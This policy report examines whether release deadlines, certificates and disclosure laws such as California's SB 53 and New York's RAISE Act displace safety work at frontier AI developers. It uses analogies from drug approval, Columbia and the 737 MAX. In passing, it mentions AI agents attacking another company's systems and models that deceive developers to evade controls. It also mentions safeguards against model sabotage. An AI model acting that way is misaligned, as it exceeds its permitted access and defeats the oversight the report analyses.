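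These deadlines apply to the reviewer, not to the developer as an AI release date does. A drug company has usually finished its main trials by the time the FDA's review period starts, so the deadline doesn't shorten them. The drug studies are therefore weak evidence about whether a launch date makes a developer run fewer tests. They are better evidence about how a fixed date affects people who have to judge somebody else's results, such as the OpenAI advisory group that had little time to analyse the GPT-4o tests.

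The FDA's experience with review deadlines also bears on how to design a licence for AI models. A slow licence could let unlicensed rivals catch up, so legislators might promise developers a decision within, say, 90 days. The FDA's experience suggests that this could make reviewers less careful as the deadline approaches. Giving reviewers more staff, or letting them pause the deadline when an application is incomplete, would protect the quality of the review better than setting a deadline alone.

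### Columbia and the 737 MAX

Official inquiries can show how a schedule affects decisions inside an organisation, because investigators can read its emails and question its managers. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam, and its report emphasised schedule pressure.

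NASA had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screen saver that counted down to the date. In October 2002, foam came off during a shuttle's launch and hit one of its boosters. Managers didn't classify this as a problem that NASA had to resolve before flying again, and two more shuttles, the second of them Columbia, took off before the team studying it was due to report.

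While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, and managers did not pursue the request. The Board concluded that the target date had influenced many decisions before the flight and might have subtly influenced how managers treated both foam strikes. But foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, so managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem, and they might have done so without a deadline.

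A regulatory approval added to the pressure on the Boeing 737 MAX programme. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that competition with Airbus had put intense cost and schedule pressure on Boeing. Boeing staff had a countdown clock for the programme in a conference room.

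Boeing also wanted regulators to let pilots of older 737s fly the new model without simulator training. This would save airlines money, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft, or $200 million on an order of 200, if simulator training was required. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more work on certification and training, and proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, later agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Many pilots learned of it only after the first crash.

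The approval gave Boeing a reason to do less of one kind of safety work, because Boeing would not have received the approval it wanted if it had trained pilots to handle the new software. A certificate that only takes up staff time does not create this incentive. Anthropic once had a similar incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. AI certificates could also create such an incentive if a developer could avoid a more demanding review by describing a new ability as a small update.

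The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees depended on Boeing more than Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants, since the auditors had other clients.

Inquiries like these can't show how often schedule pressure causes accidents, because they begin with an accident. Suppose that 80 per cent of large engineering programmes have tight schedules and that this has no effect on safety. Investigators looking into two disasters would still have a 64 per cent chance of finding a tight schedule in both. To learn whether the schedule raised the risk, they would also have to study programmes that had tight schedules and ended safely. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes an ignored warning look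 more significant than it did at the time, among many others that came to nothing.

The two inquiries still provide narrower evidence. They document specific safety measures that people requested or would normally have taken, and they link managers' reasons for refusing them to a deadline or an approval. The emails in which OpenAI's executives declined extra monitoring are the same kind of evidence.

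### How closely these industries resemble AI

AI differs from these industries in how mature its standards are, how visible harm is and how quickly products change. Each difference affects how well the results apply to AI.

| Industry | What the standard rests on | How harm becomes visible | How fast the product changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | Long experience of common hazards | Injury records | Slowly in most workplaces |
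| Factory pollution | Numerical limits for each pollutant | Samples of air and water | Slowly |
| Medicines | Clinical trials | Side effects, sometimes after years | An approved drug stays the same |
| Passenger aircraft | Detailed design and testing rules | Crashes and incident reports | Over years |
| Frontier AI | Few agreed tests for dangerous abilities | Incidents that somebody detects and discloses | Several models a year |

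Workplace auditors can check whether a machine has a guard because the danger of an unguarded machine is well understood. Preparing for that audit leads to repairs that probably prevent injuries. AI developers have few safeguards this well understood outside ordinary computer security, so the same hours of preparation may produce more documents and fewer repairs. An immature standard also leaves more of the important safety work unmeasured, so a certificate can displace more of it. A general AI certificate would therefore probably do less to reduce the most serious risks than the mildly favourable results for OHSAS 18001 suggest.

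Visible harm also helps managers correct mistakes. If a factory's safety staff spend so long on paperwork that injuries go up, the manager will see it in the figures within a year or so. A developer that moves researchers from exploratory work to certification may get no such warning. Anthropic found its break-ins only by reviewing old test runs, and a weakness that nobody has yet exploited leaves no record.

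The faster a developer's models change, the more often it may have to repeat the work of certification. An ISO certificate for a management system usually lasts three years, with shorter checks in between. If the 20 staff-weeks of preparation in the earlier example were needed once every three years, they would average fewer than 7 a year. A developer that needed the same preparation for each of six models a year would spend 120 staff-weeks a year. Even if the preparation displaced only a little safety work, it would do so again with every release.

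Fast change also makes the effects of certification harder to study. Dyreborg and colleagues could follow workplaces for three years after certification because the workplaces stayed much the same. Three years after an AI developer gets a certificate, it will probably have replaced every model the auditors saw, and may have rebuilt much of its testing with AI agents.

The Gujarat result depends less on these differences than the other results do, because it concerns auditors' incentives, which are much the same whether they audit waste water or a language model. A vague standard probably makes leniency easier, since a generous reading of a company's risk assessment is much harder to expose than a false measurement of particles in smoke.

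## Do disclosure rules counter the pressure or add to it?

Disclosure rules can expose a developer that breaks its own published promises, but none of the main rules requires developers to publish what they spend on safety or how long they test a model. In 2026, outsiders used developers' reports to find weak arguments and a possible breach of the law, and Anthropic disclosed serious lapses of its own. Whether disclosure has increased safety work is much less clear, and writing the reports takes up some of the time of the people who do that work.

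### What developers must publish or report

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can include this summary in a system card.

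Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The public can't see these summaries. A California State Assembly analysis lists this secrecy among the late amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Another Assembly analysis describes an earlier version that would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols.

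New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its publication duties are nearly the same as California's, but its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours rather than 15 days (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The regulator can pass incident reports on to the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

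The New York law also has a provision that resembles a licence requirement. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Under the bill text from the New York State Senate, the statement must include only names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The regulator can require more information, so it could perhaps ask for testing dates or the number of safety staff.

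The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. For the most powerful models, they must also test for and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Most leading Western developers, though not Meta, have signed at least the safety chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice on how to comply. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, but they publish summaries only where doing so would help to assess or reduce the risks.

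Securities law applies to Anthropic now that it has listed its shares in the United States. Listed companies must publish regular accounts and disclose certain facts that matter to investors, including a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material. They can't mislead investors about safety, but they usually don't have to disclose a fact unless a specific rule requires it or leaving it out would make another statement misleading.

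| Rules | What the public sees | What officials see | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and a report with each new model | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
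| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of training data, and some safety summaries | Technical documents, safety framework and model reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US securities law | Accounts and facts that matter to investors | Whatever investigators request | Four business days for a material cybersecurity incident | No single limit; investors can also sue |

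### Spending, testing time and missed gates

None of these rules requires developers to publish how much they spend on safety. The EU's Code comes closest, because signatories promise to give the staff who manage serious risks adequate money, people and computing power, and the AI Office can ask how they have done so. Listed companies report their total research costs, but those reveal little about safety, as Anthropic's filing showed.

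The disclosure rules also leave out testing time. A developer that cut its final tests from four weeks to one could still publish a summary of its assessments and results under SB 53. It would break the law only if it had committed to a longer period in its framework or if the summary misled readers.

A missed release gate is easier to detect because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of doing this by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards against deception and sabotage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework called for these safeguards because the company had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk.

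OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous, and that it required the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The company judged that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't, but it admitted having no definitive test and relied on indirect measures and staff judgement. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

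Outsiders could not have made this comparison without the published framework and the report on the model. But the case also gives developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks. A company that is running late can breach a promise to "test each model for at least four weeks", but it can almost never be shown to breach a promise to "test each model appropriately". Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the law sets a low minimum standard, because developers can choose their own safety plan and change it.

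SB 53 also lets a developer change a release requirement before telling the public. The developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it. It could therefore relax a requirement one day, release a model the next and publish the change four weeks later. Critics could still object, but customers would already be using the model.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. The incident must involve a death or injury, a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage), or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. Breaking into another company's systems isn't enough in itself, and it is debatable whether OpenAI's agents met any of the conditions when they attacked Hugging Face.

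Penalties in California and New York are small compared with what a delay can cost. Suppose a promised test would take two more weeks, and each week of delay would cost the developer $20 million in sales. Skipping the test would save $40 million, while California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so the developer would save money even if it were certain to be caught. The EU, by contrast, could fine a company with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million, so even a 7 per cent chance of the maximum fine would outweigh the saving. In the two states, deterrence therefore depends largely on whether customers, investors and employees react to a breach.

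### What silence can reveal

Buyers can sometimes learn from what a developer doesn't disclose. Suppose equal numbers of developers have safety levels of 1, 2 and 3, and buyers pay a price equal to the safety level they expect. If no developer discloses its level, buyers pay each one the average, 2.

If disclosure is free and buyers can check it, developers at level 3 disclose and receive 3. Buyers then know that a silent developer is at level 1 or 2, so they pay it 1.5. Developers at level 2 therefore do better by disclosing too, which leaves only those at level 1 silent. Buyers can then tell that a silent developer is at level 1, even though disclosure is voluntary.

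Now suppose disclosure costs 0.6. A developer at level 3 keeps 2.4 by disclosing, more than the 2 it would get if every developer stayed silent. Once it discloses, buyers pay silent developers 1.5, so a developer at level 2 stays silent because disclosing would leave it with only 1.4. Only level 3 discloses, and buyers can't distinguish the other two levels.

The result at a cost of 0.6 also depends on what buyers assume about silent developers. If buyers assumed from the start that every silent developer was at level 1, developers at level 2 would disclose and keep 1.4 rather than stay silent and receive 1. Large customers could therefore get more disclosure by treating a missing safety report as a sign of poor safety.

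Silence is harder to interpret when some developers don't know their own safety level. Suppose half the developers at each level have never tested for it. Developers that tested and found level 1 can then stay silent and pass as untested, and buyers pay silent developers 1.75 on average. An untested developer can expect to be paid 2.25 if it tests, because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. It will test if testing costs less than 0.5.

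A rule that makes developers publish every test result but doesn't make them test could remove the commercial incentive to test. Buyers would then infer from silence only that a company hadn't tested, so they would pay it the average of 2. Companies that tested would also earn 2 on average, but they would have to pay for the tests. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by requiring a framework that covers how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, but the developer still decides which tests to run and how thorough they should be.

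These examples depend on buyers being able to check what developers disclose, and buyers can't yet check safety spending. Anthropic estimates that 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety. If a rival publishes no such figure, that is only weak evidence that it spends a smaller share, because it may have other reasons not to publish, such as protecting its research plans or lacking reliable records.

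### What report cards did to heart surgery

Publishing a measure can also lead people to improve the measure without improving what it stands for. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates from coronary bypass surgery for individual hospitals and surgeons. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors could see signs of illness that the adjustment missed, so they could improve their scores by operating on healthier patients.

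Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients, of whom 20 are very ill. With surgery, 1 per cent of the healthier patients and 10 per cent of the very ill die. Without it, 20 per cent of the very ill die. If the hospital operates on everyone, expected deaths are 2.8, a surgical death rate of 2.8 per cent. If it turns away the very ill, its surgical death rate falls to 1 per cent, but expected deaths among all 100 patients rise to 4.8. Adjusting the surgical death rate perfectly for how ill patients are would remove the reward for turning away the very ill.

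Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this pattern in the records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994, comparing New York and Pennsylvania with states that had no report cards. They followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not surgeons operated, so a hospital couldn't look better in the study by refusing difficult cases.

After the report cards appeared, surgery shifted towards healthier patients. Very ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which was probably an improvement. But overall, costs rose and health outcomes worsened, mainly among sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

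The study covers only two states and the first few years, before hospitals had much time to fix the weaknesses that the scores revealed. Something else may have changed in those states at the same time. New York's own figures showed a large fall in deaths after bypass surgery, even when adjusted for patients' illness, and researchers still disagree about how much of it came from better care. The study is good evidence that published scores can lead to selection, but it doesn't show that they always do more harm than good.

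AI developers can be selective in similar ways. They can describe a release as a small update, or keep a model for internal use and report on it only in a confidential summary. They can also choose tests that a model is likely to pass. The report cards at least measured deaths, which matter in themselves. System cards mostly describe tests whose link to real harm is uncertain, so a better result may be even weaker evidence of real improvement.

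### Late system cards

Before SB 53 took effect, developers sometimes published their safety reports after launch, or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an experimental model and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later.

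All three developers had little to lose by publishing late or not publishing, and Google and OpenAI could justify this by how they had labelled their models. SB 53 now requires the report by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. OpenAI published its report on GPT-5.3-Codex when it released the model, which helped the Midas Project challenge the release within days.

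But a report due on launch day adds work in the final weeks, when testing is most likely to run late. The people who understand the test results probably also have to write about them. The EU's Code lets a developer acting in good faith submit an interim report at launch and the full one up to 15 business days later. This takes some pressure off the writers, but officials wait longer for the details.

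### Two risk reports from Anthropic

Anthropic publishes company-wide risk reports that include models it uses only internally. It released the first, *Risk Report* (2026), in February and planned to publish one every three to six months. The report rated the risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development as "very low". Anthropic said that the report did not aim to satisfy every legal requirement and that the company would write separate documents where the law differed. One developer may therefore have to explain similar risks several times.

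In May, METR published its review of the section on automated research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence of the overall risk because of its small sample, its wording and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR added that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, before automating it completely.

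METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence that appeared after the model's release suggested the model couldn't do this kind of research. The review found Anthropic's reasoning weak, but did not find the model more dangerous than Anthropic had described. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. It also recommended larger and more detailed surveys, which would change the safety work itself if Anthropic carried them out.

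Anthropic's August report disclosed a more serious failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's bioweapon filters did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and many of the outside companies that vetted them could not have kept out even a less capable attacker. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of suspicious conversations, so reviewing them later required going back to the raw transcripts.

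Anthropic then used another of its models to search every message people sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

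Having to write the February report did not lead Anthropic to find the gap while it was still open, because the company had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. In August it revised the February rating for this kind of weapon from "very low" to "low". Publishing the August report didn't prompt the repair either, because the filters had been back on for about four months by then. Knowing that they would have to publish may have made staff investigate more thoroughly, but outsiders can't tell.

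The safety report's publication date may also have cut short some of the work behind it. Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to review a draft section. Its criticisms included that one passage was more reassuring than the full record supported, and that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. According to The Next Web, Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said it would have been worth addressing these two in more detail with more time, but it published anyway.

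Anthropic had also changed the definition of one of its thresholds from AI that could "significantly help" people create novel biological or chemical weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models might significantly help people create such weapons but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic published both versions, so readers could see the change, but disclosure did not stop the company from making it.

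In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to hold back a model that is obviously dangerous but technically under the threshold. If he is right, outsiders learn more from how a company behaves than from whether its models have formally crossed a threshold. He adds that developers know in advance what they will measure, so they are likely to manage it.

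Mowshowitz nevertheless thought slightly better of Anthropic after reading 186 pages that disclosed many of its mistakes. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but he had not expected the company to reveal them. If more readers reacted this way, developers would have less reason to hide their failures. Headlines tend to have the opposite effect, because they compare a company that admitted a lapse with rivals that have said nothing. The Next Web pointed out that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

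So far, there is better evidence that disclosure reveals problems than that it changes conduct. This is partly because outsiders don't see the weaknesses that companies fix before publication to avoid having to describe them, only the ones left unfixed.

### Publishing safety compute and setting a minimum

Several proposals would make developers reveal more. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that frontier companies should again share information about how they develop AI, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues more broadly for open research, in response to the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. Open research would let outsiders see which lines of work were dangerous, but rivals could copy methods that make models more capable.

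A single figure for safety compute would reveal far less. If developers published it every quarter with the same definitions, outsiders could at least see large changes, although relabelling shared work could still distort the figures.

Gan reports that the AI Futures Project would go further and set minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers. The customer minimum would limit how much compute a developer could take from customers for safety research, so any large increase in safety research would have to come from capability research.

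A minimum safety share makes relabelling more tempting. In the earlier example, the reported share was 6 per cent under the strictest counting rule and 16 per cent under the loosest. A 15 per cent minimum would force the company to more than double its safety research under the strictest rule but would change nothing under the loosest. A developer that already spent more than the minimum could also cut back to it.

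A fixed minimum might not direct compute to safety at the best time either. In Gan's simulations, the 51 per cent chance of catastrophe mentioned earlier came from starting with more than a third of all compute in safety and reducing the share later. Holding the share constant at about 15 per cent, with the same loss of customer services, gave a 58 per cent chance. Early research helps more because its results protect every later model, as long as the knowledge remains useful.

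The think tank IFP proposes a more conditional rule. If automated AI research passed a danger threshold, policy would encourage developers to move resources from the risky activities into making that research safer, preparing society for it, or spreading the use of existing AI. A company could therefore respond by serving more customers without doing more safety research. That might still reduce the danger by slowing risky work, but it would not raise safety investment.

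### Reporting testing time

A developer could publish four dates for each model: when it finished the version it planned to release, when testers got access, when decision-makers received the results and when the model launched. This would take almost no work, because the company must already know the dates. After the launch, the dates would also reveal little that rivals could use.

The dates would have shown that testing fell from 4 weeks to 1.6 in the earlier 20-week plan. Over several releases, they would also show whether testing got shorter whenever building ran late. That would give outsiders direct evidence of how release dates affect testing, which they now have to infer from leaks.

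Developers could game this measure as well. A company could finish its tests in three days and then wait another three weeks to release the model, or begin the test period with an early version and test the final one only briefly. This would be harder if developers also reported the hours people spent on testing and any major changes to the model after the tests began. Regulators should probably not set the same minimum period for every model, because minor updates need less testing.

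### Protecting employees who report problems

SB 53 protects some employees who report a danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If a developer punishes such an employee, it must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and must normally share the reports with directors and senior managers at least quarterly. The RAISE Act has no comparable section.

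The whistleblower protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that monitoring was off would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Late amendments listed in the California State Assembly analysis also removed contractors from the protection, yet contractors may see problems that employees miss. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work.

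An employee's protection can also depend on how specific the company's framework is. Suppose a manager cuts testing from four weeks to one. If the company promised four weeks in its framework, an employee can report the cut as a breach of SB 53. If it promised only appropriate testing, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the cut creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, which is much harder to show. Adding testing times to the frameworks would therefore strengthen whistleblower protection too. Developers reasonably worry about employees leaking trade secrets, but reports to officials under SB 53 are already exempt from California's public records law.

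### Putting evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could check much of what published figures leave out. They could check how projects were labelled, compare the original test schedule with what happened, and find out whether managers had refused a request for more monitoring. Developers wouldn't know the evaluators' questions in advance, so they would find it harder to prepare only the work that outsiders normally see. Evaluators could then see some of the unmeasured safety work without reducing it to a score.

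This access takes staff time. If five evaluators each needed two hours a week from ten employees, the company would lose 100 hours a week, the equivalent of two or three full-time staff. That is little for a large developer, but the evaluators would often need the few people who understand a particular test, especially just before a launch. Evaluators could save some of that time by reading existing messages and records, but critics say OpenAI's new assessors lack access to these.

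The need for secrecy is a more serious objection, because an evaluator who reads internal messages will see unreleased products and research methods. Developers can require confidentiality, as Anthropic did when it gave METR non-public material for a review. But if the company can also decide what evaluators publish, the public may see only favorable findings. One compromise would let evaluators describe any missed gate, shortened test or refused safety request in general terms, and let the company remove only technical details.

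Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could begin to test this because it can demand an outside review of the risk reports. According to The Next Web, it had not done so for the August report.
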